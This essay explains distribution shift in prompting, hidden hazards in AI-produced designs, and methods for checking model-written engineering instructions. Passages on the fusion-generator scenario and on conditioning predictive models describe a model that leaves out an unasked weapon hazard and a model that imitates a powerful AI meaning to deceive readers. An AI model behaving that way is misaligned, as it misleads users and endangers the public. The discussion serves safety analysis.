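Other researchers have found behaviour much closer to the formula. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (2025) reports that a GPT-2 model given examples of an unfamiliar function behaved as though it were fitting a function from its training to those examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, had already proved that in their setting in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, and that it can work even when the prompt looks very unlike the training text. That would cover a familiar calculation in a company's odd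 format, but not a calculation that is new to the model. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that language models can learn truly new tasks from a prompt but struggle to fully overcome preferences from their training. So when the examples use a company's unusual margin, the usual one may still influence the model's answer.

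A developer can include more unusual tasks in the training text, but *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) shows that this involves a trade-off. The paper describes each task by a number θ and compares training distributions in which extreme tasks are more or less rare. Under a standard normal distribution, a task at θ = 10 is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times less probable than one at θ = 5. Under a heavy-tailed alternative, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is only about 14 times less probable, so a few demonstrations can make up the difference. But a heavy-tailed training set is harder to learn from, and with limited data the model generalizes worse. Azizian and Hasan confirmed the trade-off on simulated numerical processes, not on text. Users can't change the training distribution, but when a task is of a rare kind, they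 can supply more evidence, such as worked solutions and the formula itself.

### Correct steps that end in a wrong answer

The pump instructions were fluent but wrong. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) produced the same combination under controlled conditions in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. They trained language models from scratch to perform two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem asked for two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

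When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, the models got the entire solution right every time. In another test, the training included three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, so only the combination of operations was new. The models got 0.01% of those solutions entirely right. They got none entirely right when the test used an operation that had never appeared in training.

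| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Reasoning correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except move–move | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except replace–replace | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move only | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move–replace only | Replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models wrote correct reasoning and then a wrong answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues explain that the models fell back on the most similar pair of operations they had seen. For instance, a model that had learned to follow a move with a replacement would correctly turn APPLE into PPLEA, but then replace the letters to get CCYRN instead of moving them again to get PLEAP. In the last two rows, the order of the operations doesn't affect the result, so the models reached the right answer even though their reasoning was wrong.

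The pump example shows why valid steps in an engineering instruction don't guarantee a correct answer. In the 230 V problems, choosing a cable by current alone gave the right size every time, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the missing step.

The paper also offers a theorem. If the loss (the penalty for a wrong output) lies between 0 and B, then with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

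Here Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no cases in common. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is at least B, the largest possible error, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the error. A test on a pair of operations that never occurred in training has a Δ close to 1. The theorem is therefore consistent with the collapse but doesn't predict it, and the evidence for the collapse comes from the experiment.

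The experiment's implications for large models are open to argument. The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch, and report that the pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. But a model trained on only three pairs of operations has had little chance to learn that operations can be combined freely. Goddard and colleagues' results suggest that far more varied training could change this, and a commercial model's training text contains a great many combinations of steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues also found that when they added examples of the missing kind to the training data, a proportion of 0.015% was generally enough for the model to adapt quickly. Someone who writes prompts for a public assistant can't retrain it, so they have to put the missing step in the prompt.

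### Large models and a target unlike the demonstrations

The demonstration gap has been harder to study in large models because they may already know the task from training. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) avoided this problem by using nine formal tasks, some in made-up alphabets, that forced the models to rely on the demonstrations. The tasks included checking a path through a maze, deciding whether one string is the reverse of another, and calculating a vending machine's balance after a series of payments and purchases. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Each made 1.89 million test predictions from prompts with up to 100 demonstrations.

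Under De Wynter's strict definition, a system has learned a task only if its error stays below a set limit on cases drawn from any distribution, not just the one its examples came from. Least squares meets this standard for straight lines, but the rule of sizing cable by current alone does not, because it fails for 12 V supplies.

De Wynter found that when a prompt contained many demonstrations, their order and the number with each answer had little effect on accuracy. Even prompts whose instructions were random words did nearly as well as normal ones. But accuracy fell as the test cases differed more from the demonstrations, especially when the prompt asked for a chain of thought or the model had optimized its own instructions on a set of examples. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt rather than the relationships that define the task. In about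 half of the tasks, simple conventional methods such as decision trees beat the models' average accuracy.

Solutions should still show their steps, because a reader can then see that the pump's solution never mentions voltage.

Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than an engineer would normally write. The model could not use prior knowledge on these tasks, but it can use plenty in a battery or cable calculation, so the result doesn't justify collecting a hundred solved cable problems. It suggests that a model may need more than two or three examples to follow a private rule unlike anything in the training text, unless the prompt can state the rule outright.

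There is a further complication for a prompt that relies on a single sentence to request the voltage check. In de Wynter's formula, the probability of an answer is proportional to a product that contains one factor for the instruction and one for every demonstration:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(instruction | answer) × P(demonstration 1 | answer) × P(demonstration 2 | answer) × …

If the model gives the instruction to perform the check no more weight than a single demonstration, the instruction will have little effect against fifty solutions that omit the check. Instruction-tuned models probably give instructions more weight than this, but including the check in every solution is still safer, particularly in a long prompt.

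De Wynter tested four models from 2023 and 2024, and excluded reasoning models because users can't control their chain of thought. The finding that the tested models rely on regularities in the prompt may not apply to a current model that works through the physics before it answers.

### Whether larger models cope better

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that robustness to distribution shift grows with a model's capacity. For a simplified transformer with linear attention, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in the worst case:

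worst-case error ≤ normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

Here ρ is the size of the shift, d the number of inputs, m the size of each attention head and N the number of demonstrations. Of these, C₁ and C₂ depend only on d. If the middle term sets the limit, the tolerable shift grows with the square root of m, so a model needs four times the capacity to tolerate twice the shift. In experiments on artificial data, the exponent on m was 0.45 instead of 0.5. More demonstrations shrink every term except the middle one, so they can't fully make up for a model that is too small.

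The researchers then tested 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion weights. They flipped the labels of some demonstrations and recorded the largest proportion of flipped labels at which a model still classified 70% of the targets correctly. Within the Qwen2.5 family, with eight demonstrations, this proportion rose from 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-weight model to 0.59 for the 3-billion-weight one. With four demonstrations, the 7-billion-weight model did slightly worse than the 3-billion-weight one (0.57 against 0.60). The paper doesn't explain how some of these figures can exceed 0.5 when it also says that the tests flipped at most half of the labels. Models of any size that couldn't do the task with correct demonstrations tolerated almost no flipped labels.

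Testing a model with flipped labels is also a poor way to measure how it handles a new kind of problem. The model can still answer correctly by ignoring the demonstrations and relying on what it already knows, as many of Min and colleagues' models seemed to do with random labels. This helps when the prompt is badly made, but it fails when the task depends on a company's private rule, because the model can learn that rule only from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues recognise part of this problem in their film-review test and call it "pseudo-robustness".

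A user can reasonably expect a large current model to handle unusual problems better than a small one, but these studies can't show how much of the benefit comes from size. Larger commercial models have usually also had more varied training, and Goddard and colleagues found that this variety mattered when depth did not.

### Breaking an unfamiliar task into familiar parts

Choosing demonstrations well can matter much more than size. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) starts from demonstrations that fit more than one rule. A prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", but the two rules give different answers for the United States. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals. Similarly, demonstrations that use short 230 V cables fit both "size by current" and "size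 by current, then check the voltage".

Tong and colleagues express this as a bound. If the model knows the task from training, then for a large enough number of demonstrations N,

error ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε

The rate α measures how well each demonstration separates the intended rule from the closest alternative, β covers effects that don't depend on N, and ε is the part of the error that demonstrations can't remove. After eight demonstrations (N = 8), e^(−αN) is 0.45 if α is 0.1, but 0.02 if α is 0.5. If the demonstrations fit two rules equally well, α is zero and adding more of the same kind doesn't reduce the error.

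They tested the idea on a task in which the model had to name a sport associated with a country. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights was right 16.4% of the time when its eight demonstrations fitted several rules, and 55.9% of the time when they pointed to one rule. The figures for the 235-billion-weight version were 20.2% and 60.2%. Demonstrations that pointed to one rule raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in both models, compared with about four points from using the larger model.

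The large model handled unfamiliar notation better when the demonstrations used it consistently. When every demonstration used × to mean addition, its predictions became steadier as the number of demonstrations rose toward 50, but they stayed erratic when the symbol varied between demonstrations. A company can probably use its own symbol for cable area, as long as all its solutions use the same one.

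None of this helps if the model has never learned the task. Tong and colleagues' answer is to break the task into steps that the model does know. If step k has its own values of β, α and ε, the error of the whole procedure is at most the sum over the steps:

error ≤ Σ (βₖe^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

A procedure fails if any of its steps fails, so the number of steps and the reliability of each both matter. If five independent steps each fail 2% of the time, the procedure fails 9.6% of the time. If one of those steps fails 30% of the time instead, the procedure fails 35% of the time.

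The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B further on six-digit addition, then had it add seven-digit numbers. A good plan used only operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplication by ten. A bad plan included seven-digit additions among its steps. With the good plan, the probability the model gave to the correct output varied less from step to step. With the bad plan, the model did worse than when it answered without a plan. Breaking a task down therefore helps only if the parts are easier for the model than the whole.

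For the pump, the plan could be a list in the prompt:

> 1. Find the smallest size rated for the current.
> 2. Calculate the area that keeps the voltage drop to 3% of the supply voltage.
> 3. Choose the smallest stock size that satisfies both.

The results are 1.5 mm², 9.7 mm² and 10 mm². Each step is an ordinary calculation, even if no demonstration has ever combined them.

In a slightly harder problem, the 3 A lamp, 10 m from the battery, shares the pump's cable. The first 10 m then carries 8 A and the second 10 m carries 5 A. On 10 mm² cable, the two parts lose 0.28 V and 0.175 V, a total of 0.455 V or 3.8%, so the cable fails the check. On 16 mm² cable, the total is 0.28 V or 2.4%, and it passes. A model that can calculate the drop in one piece of cable can also solve this problem if the plan includes the steps of dividing the cable at the lamp, finding the current in each part and adding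 the losses.

Tong and colleagues assume that someone supplies the plan, and they leave open how a model would find one, which is the harder part of an unfamiliar job. A plausible but wrong plan would size a cable for each load separately, giving 10 mm² for the pump and 4 mm² for the lamp. These sizes are correct for separate cables but too small for the shared one.

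## Asking for a design that nobody has built

The cable shared by the pump and the lamp needed only a new combination of familiar steps, which an electrician could have planned. Distribution shift is most extreme when engineers have never solved the target problem, because nobody can supply a plan and every demonstration in the prompt has to come from an easier problem. The design will probably fail, but one that works can still be a bad result.

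### A generator that works

John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) assumes that the model can produce a working design. Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to GPT-3, for a cheap, simple fusion generator that could be built in a garage to power a house. The generator works as promised, and the user publishes the plans, never having thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but it had no reason to mention this unasked. People discover the danger only after the plans have spread widely.

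Wentworth concluded that restricting an AI system to reversible actions would not prevent this, because the system only shared information and nobody can take back a published plan. He also argued that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. Relying on careful users mostly works for a table saw because its dangers are obvious. A powerful model is most useful for problems too complicated for people, where people are least likely to see the hazards.

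One commenter objected that nothing is inherently safe, not even a knife, and that an argument about risk should show that the risk is worth the effort of reducing it. Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear, until somebody attached a small rubber wheel to its lever. Careful pilots could not have made up for the design fault indefinitely. Designers who deal with a hazard themselves have to get it right only once, instead of relying on users to get it right every time.

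If one design in 1,000 has a serious hazard that its user misses, the chance of at least one such miss over 1,000 designs is 63%. The commenter found the clarified argument more convincing but still too strong, because accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen and build tools to prevent them. If the chance of a miss halves after every 100 designs, the 63% drops to 18%.

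Which of them is right depends on whether people get to learn from early mistakes. They do with pumps and cables, since a burnt-out pump teaches its owner something and harms few other people, but the first mistake in a published plan for a weapon may do serious harm. Another commenter correctly pointed out that a human inventor could make the same oversight without a language model. But a model that anyone can consult would produce far more designs than human inventors do, so there would be more chances to miss something.

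Two other ideas from the discussion would change the system instead of the user. The system could infer from the user's values that they would not want a generator that endangers the world, though it might get those values slightly wrong. Or it could withhold the design until the user showed that they understood the consequences, but this would cover only the consequences the system had worked out. An easier habit is for the user to ask about hazards in general every time, because they don't need to suspect a bomb to ask.

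### Why a text predictor might not get that far

A different reply to Wentworth disputed the premise that GPT-N would produce a working design at all. It runs roughly like this:

1. A text predictor continues a prompt with whatever would probably follow it in text like its training text.
2. Text about fusion generators either says that nobody has built a working one or comes from cranks and novelists.
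3. A model could hardly learn enough about fusion to design a generator without also learning that none exists.
4. When a prompt announces a working design, the most probable continuation is therefore more crank writing or more fiction.

The third step means that extra knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because a better predictor would be more certain that the document is not genuine. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* makes the same point about such models in general, that a prompt selects outcomes by how likely they are rather than how good they are. For example, a model asked for a lot of paperclips describes someone buying them in a shop.

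Careful demonstrations, which suggest a careful kind of document, don't help much either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text announcing a garage fusion generator is fiction with probability 90%, crank writing with probability 9.99% and genuine with probability 0.01%. Suppose also that an entry in the text is a careful worked solution with probability 0.1 if the text is fiction, 0.5 if it is crank writing and 0.9 if it is genuine. Three careful demonstrations then change the probabilities as follows.

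| Kind of document | Before | After three careful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 90% | 6.7% |
| Crank writing | 9.99% | 92.8% |
| Genuine | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The demonstrations reduce the probability of fiction to almost nothing, but most of the lost probability shifts to writing by cranks, who also number their steps and carry units through their calculations. This may be worse for the user, because fiction is easier to recognise.

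Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give an example of such a continuation from GPT-3.5 in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. When they prompted it with only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it began by writing that, unfortunately, no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research organisation in the field, the model presented what it called a full solution and outlined what the report would contain. They acknowledge that the second document claims to solve the problem, but that nobody can tell from the text whether it was the model's best attempt. GPT-3.5 was also fine-tuned, so it is an imperfect example of pure text prediction.

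### The inventors who publish

According to the same reply, if the model did produce a real design, it would be about as safe as one from a typical human author who might have written such a text, and authors who publish are not typical of everyone who could write one.

Suppose that every easy design for a fusion generator can be turned into a bomb, and that 1,000 people could invent such a design. Of these, 990 notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other ten miss it and publish. A model that imitates published text can then imitate only those ten, so it will continue a prompt that begins like their articles as someone who missed the danger would.

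The result depends heavily on the silence of the other 990. If some of them publish anyway, with a warning, the proportions change quickly:

| Inventors who notice the hazard but publish | Published designs | Share from inventors who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% |
| 1% | about 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 109 | 9% |
| All | 1,000 | 1% |

It is at least plausible that almost nobody would publish a design that doubles as a weapon. The commenter also applied the argument to radiation leaks and to generators that explode when the materials are impure, where it seems weaker. An inventor who discovers a leak would more likely add shielding and publish the improved design than say nothing, so most published designs would include the precaution.

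Ordinary engineering files can have a similar gap. An installer's records contain the jobs that went ahead, but may omit those the installer turned down as unsafe. A prompt that takes all its examples from those records may therefore contain no refusals. Adding one example whose correct answer is "do not install this" would fix that, but someone has to remember such a case.

### Asking for a paper from the future

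If the model treats the prompt as crank writing or fiction, one remedy is to make the prompt look like a different kind of document. A participant in the discussion suggested training a model on text labelled with its year of publication and subject, then prompting it with the labels for a peer-reviewed physics paper from 2040. Software can collect labels such as dates, authors and web addresses. Another participant wanted to train on papers that apply a method from one field to another, so that the model might suggest new transfers for people to test. Those papers are much harder to label, because someone has to understand each one.

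Hubinger and colleagues develop the idea of labels in detail, mainly for research on making AI safe, but they expect the same problems and techniques to apply to any equally hard task. They would insert tags with the date and web address at random points in the training text, so that a prompt can later specify both. They note that such a prompt sets what the model has supposedly observed, not what is true. A journal page announcing a working generator could appear in a world where the generator works, but also in one where its inventors made a mistake or someone mislabelled a work of fiction.

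A future date adds another difficulty because the training text has no documents from 2040. The model might predict what physicists will write by then, or it might imitate people today who pretend to be writing in 2040. Hubinger and colleagues think that the models of the time mostly did the second. When they asked an earlier version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. The model was inconsistent, though, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues that an article was fake, such as snow in New York in July. They conclude that the model treated text about the future as fiction, but they call this a weak belief.

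Developers could train a model on text in date order, so that it always predicts text later than anything it has seen. But most of these predictions would be only a short time ahead, and Hubinger and colleagues note that training on short intervals may not generalize to long ones.

The user can also add evidence that the document is genuine. Hubinger and colleagues suggest independent technical analyses, news reports from reliable outlets and signed endorsements from experts. In the invented example above, crank writing was about 170 times as probable as a genuine document after three demonstrations. If each piece of evidence is ten times as likely to accompany a genuine document as a crank one, three pieces make the genuine document about six times as probable as the crank one. This assumes that the pieces are independent, which they are not if the same person made them all up for the prompt.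 A model might well assign a high probability to that explanation. It could then continue the prompt with more specifications for the generator instead of producing a design.

A prompt that presents an astonishing piece of research may lead a model to predict text by a powerful AI system, possibly one that means to deceive its readers. That would be worse than predicting a hoax, and even a rough imitation of such a text could be dangerous to follow. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. This part of the argument is speculative and applies to a model that predicts documents very well, but it gives a reason not to make the claims in a prompt as extravagant as possible.

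A more cautious approach is to ask for work only a few years ahead, in a world much like the present one. This suits a model that cannot generalise far from its training text, but it yields less, because a five-year prediction will not contain the generator if it is thirty years away. One could feed each prediction back as though it existed today and ask for the next five years, but this brings back the original difficulty, because the prompt would then describe a world in which five years of research had appeared overnight.

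### New mathematics in 2026

All of this treats a model as a predictor of documents. Current reasoning models are also rewarded in training for answers that pass a program's check, whether or not anyone has published anything like them. The four-step argument therefore no longer rules out a solution to an unsolved problem. Mathematics is the best place to look for such a solution, because a computer can check a proof.

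An early claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Finding them was useful, but it fits the old account, in which a model can reproduce a solution only if somebody has already written it.

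The results of 2026 don't fit it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each of which solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. They came from an internal version of Astra, a model the company had not yet released. According to a company statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Quartz (2026) reported that the word did not appear in the files.

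We can't tell from these successes how often the method fails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. He took the cost to be under $2,000 per problem, although the statement that Zvi quotes can also be read as $2,000 for all ten. On Willison's reading, ten solutions from 20 attempts would cost $4,000 each, and ten from 1,000 attempts would cost $200,000 each. An engineer who wants to know whether a model can solve a particular problem needs the success rate, which the announcement leaves out.

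In September, OpenAI announced a much larger result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the equations can sometimes "blow up". In the case OpenAI's system described, a vortex tightens and spins ever faster, without limit, although its total energy stays finite. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 copies of the model exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, and that another model needed 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean. Nobody outside the company had verified the result when OpenAI announced it.

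Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. One said the paper was not written for humans. An engineer with a design like that could confirm that it passed its tests but would struggle to repair it or adapt it to another site.

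The problem was also closer to being solved than a garage fusion generator is. Mathematicians told NPR that people in the field were already closing in on a solution, and OpenAI's system had first worked on a related, somewhat easier problem. Still, the proof was not in the training text. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances. We can no longer safely assume that a model given an unsolved problem can only repeat failed attempts.

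A computer check covers only the problem exactly as somebody wrote it down. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. If so, the logic can be flawless while mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the question they cared about. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers its attempts at ten research-level problems, also said that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

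### Why machines are harder

There seems to be no comparable public result for a physical machine. OpenAI's ten results are all in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and current systems still fail on many CAD parts whose correct shape is already known. One likely reason is that machine designs are expensive to check.

Suppose one in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem is correct. Among 5,000 attempts, about five will be correct, and a perfect checker will find them. A checker that also passes 1% of the wrong attempts will let through about 50 of those, so an attempt that passes will have only about a 9% chance of being right. The proof checker Lean is close to perfect, but a simulation of a machine can pass a wrong design because it can leave out a physical effect that matters.

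Fusion is hard even by engineering standards. Google DeepMind (2026) describes plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, as highly complex, with much of its physics still poorly understood. Reactors are extremely expensive, and most researchers share about ten leading facilities. If each facility could test one design a week, 5,000 designs would take almost ten years. Running the imperfect simulation first would leave 55 designs, which the facilities could test in six weeks. This calculation is optimistic because a new design would usually need a new machine. Still, it suggests that a model could help soonest by proposing candidates for a simulation to narrow down before anyone builds one.

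A working check would also weaken the silent-inventor argument, because a model that finds its own design by trial and error doesn't have to imitate the 1% who published. But a program that tests whether a generator produces more power than it uses will pass Wentworth's generator, because nobody wrote it to check for a bomb.

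## Checking the instructions before anyone follows them

If a procedure has 20 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. About one procedure in three then contains a wrong step, although a reader who checks a single step will almost always find it correct. For 95% of such procedures to be free of errors, each step would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

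Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes failures to key tokens, the points where reasoning can go wrong. If only five of the 20 steps contain such a point and the rest are certain to be right, the whole procedure is right 90% of the time. A checker with little time should therefore start with the steps that require choosing a rule, rating or method.

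The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive, with an invented job as the example. A sealed 200-litre tank has to heat water from 15 °C to 60 °C in two hours. All the demonstrations in the prompt concern open tanks, and the model writes:

> 1. Energy: 200 kg × 4.19 kJ/(kg·K) × 45 K = 37,710 kJ.
> 2. Power: 37,710 kJ / 7,200 s = 5.2 kW. Choose a 6 kW element.
> 3. With the supply off, fit the element and thermostat, fill the tank and close the inlet valve.
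> 4. Switch on and set the thermostat to 60 °C.

The arithmetic is right, but the instructions are dangerous. Water expands by about 1.6% between these temperatures, which is 3.2 litres here. In an open tank the level rises slightly, but a sealed tank may burst unless it has a relief valve and room for the extra water.

### Units, recalculation and data sheets

Checking units and orders of magnitude takes a minute. If the model had divided by two hours instead of 7,200 seconds, it would have got 18,855 kilojoules per hour and might have labelled the result kilowatts. The units don't match, and 18,855 kW is enough to run more than 6,000 kettles. The check catches missing conversions and misplaced decimal points, but it misses a wrong factor that has no unit, such as a forgotten 2, and the heater's instructions pass it.

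An independent recalculation starts from the problem statement rather than the model's steps. It would catch a solution that wrongly used a temperature rise of 25 K and arrived at 2.9 kW, which has the right unit and a plausible size. Repeating the model's steps on a calculator would not reveal the error.

A program can do the recalculation. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 competition mathematics questions and took the most common answer from 16 replies. Each model then wrote eight programs per question, and the researchers replaced the answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 and made no right answers wrong. When the researchers applied the same rule to eight more replies in ordinary reasoning instead of programs, the answer hardly ever changed. They also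 had a stronger model correct a weaker one, but found no advantage over using the stronger model alone.

The gain from the programs is small, and Ma and Zhang point out that a program can run successfully without solving the original problem. A program for the heater would confirm the 5.2 kW figure but still leave out the relief valve.

Comparing the instructions with a standard or data sheet takes longer because someone has to find the right document. It catches invented part numbers and wrong ratings, such as the load limit GPT-4 overstated for a pair of shelf brackets. For the heater, the sheet might show that the element produces 6 kW at 240 V. At 230 V it produces 6 × (230/240)² = 5.5 kW, which is still enough. The tank's installation manual should also require a relief valve, so this check can catch the dangerous fault if the reader looks up the tank as well as the element. It misses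 faults in conditions the document doesn't cover, and it gives false reassurance if the document is for a different type of tank.

### Asking the model to check its own work

Asking a model to review its answer takes little effort, but the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts how often 29 open-weight models corrected wrong answers and how often they made correct answers wrong when revising without new information. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on a reading-comprehension test and for 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics. On the mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 answers and made 44 wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started with 92% correct, corrected 27 and made 31 wrong, although many of its chains of thought had hit a length limit.

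The starting accuracy A explains much of the contrast:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × repair rate − A × spoiling rate

Suppose a second check corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 14 percentage points, while one that starts at 95% loses 0.4, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil.

Revision works better when the model has explicit conditions to check its answer against. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic problems that required finding values to satisfy a list of conditions. Revision raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It changed no more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong in any of the models. On two harder sets of reasoning and knowledge questions,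 that figure reached 13%, and Haiku's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5% on one group of these questions.

For the heater instructions, "Check where the extra water goes at 60 °C" is therefore likely to work better than "check your answer". But a user has to think of expansion to ask for that check, and a user who thinks of expansion has already found the fault.

Presenting the instructions as someone else's may also help. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared errors in a model's own output with the same errors from an outside source. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning that models left uncorrected about that share of the errors they could correct when the source was external. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the figure was 41.4%. Pasting the instructions into a new conversation, as a colleague's draft to review, takes no more effort than asking for a second look.

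Outside feedback is information the model didn't have when it answered, such as an error message, a measurement or the tank's manual. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports average gains with and without outside resources, but the gains were steadier with them. For the heater, adding the manual to the prompt supplies the missing requirement, which another request to think harder about the same open-tank demonstrations doesn't.

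### When every sample agrees

Self-consistency means running the same prompt many times and keeping the most common answer. With PaLM 540B, an older Google model, 40 samples raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The method works when wrong answers scatter. If 40% of the samples correctly choose a 6 kW element and the other 60% split evenly over six wrong sizes, 6 kW wins the vote, but if that 60% all choose the same wrong size, that size wins.

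A page of instructions has no single answer to tally across samples, so the user has to compare items such as the heating element size, the order of the steps and the precautions. Differences reveal calculation errors and gaps in the problem statement, but not faults that every sample shares. All the samples come from the same weights and prompt, so sixteen sets of heater instructions could all omit the relief valve.

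*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much N samples are worth when their errors have an average correlation ρ:

effective number of samples = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, eight samples are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 3.3. If every sample copies the same bad rule, ρ is 1 and a thousand samples count as one. The paper reports that assigning a different reasoning strategy to each sample didn't fix this.

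Agreement can even be a slightly bad sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of prompts teach a bad rule. The bad rule is simpler than the right one, so all eight samples agree on its result 95% of the time, while they agree on the right result only 70% of the time. Among the unanimous cases, the share with a bad rule is

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 13%

which is more than the original 10%.

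Reasoning models make fewer errors but repeat them more consistently. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also cut the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. As a result, voting was about as useful overall in both modes, but errors that remain with reasoning are harder to find by asking the model again.

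*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that, on 1,037 questions from law-school admission tests, a vote over five samples from GPT-5 corrected 18 answers and made no correct answers wrong. On the questions that the leading models still missed, all five samples typically gave the same wrong answer. Agreement can be much less reliable on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 samples per question on graduate-level science. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and dates from 2025, so the exact figure is weak evidence about current systems.

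Polling different models is of limited help because they share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

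### Changing the demonstrations

If changing the demonstrations changes the answer, the answer depends on something in them that may not apply to the problem. Reordering them is the quickest test, but with the open-tank demonstrations, the model omits the relief valve in every order. Removing them all is more informative here, because without the open-tank pattern the model may mention the valve, as manuals for sealed tanks do. The user can also replace one demonstration with a solved sealed-tank problem. If the answer then includes the valve, the original demonstrations probably caused the omission.

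Another test is to change the target problem in a way that has a predictable effect. For example, heating twice as much water takes twice as much energy. If the model still chooses a 6 kW element for 400 litres, it has probably copied the size. None of these tests catches a mistake that comes from the training text and appears under every prompt.

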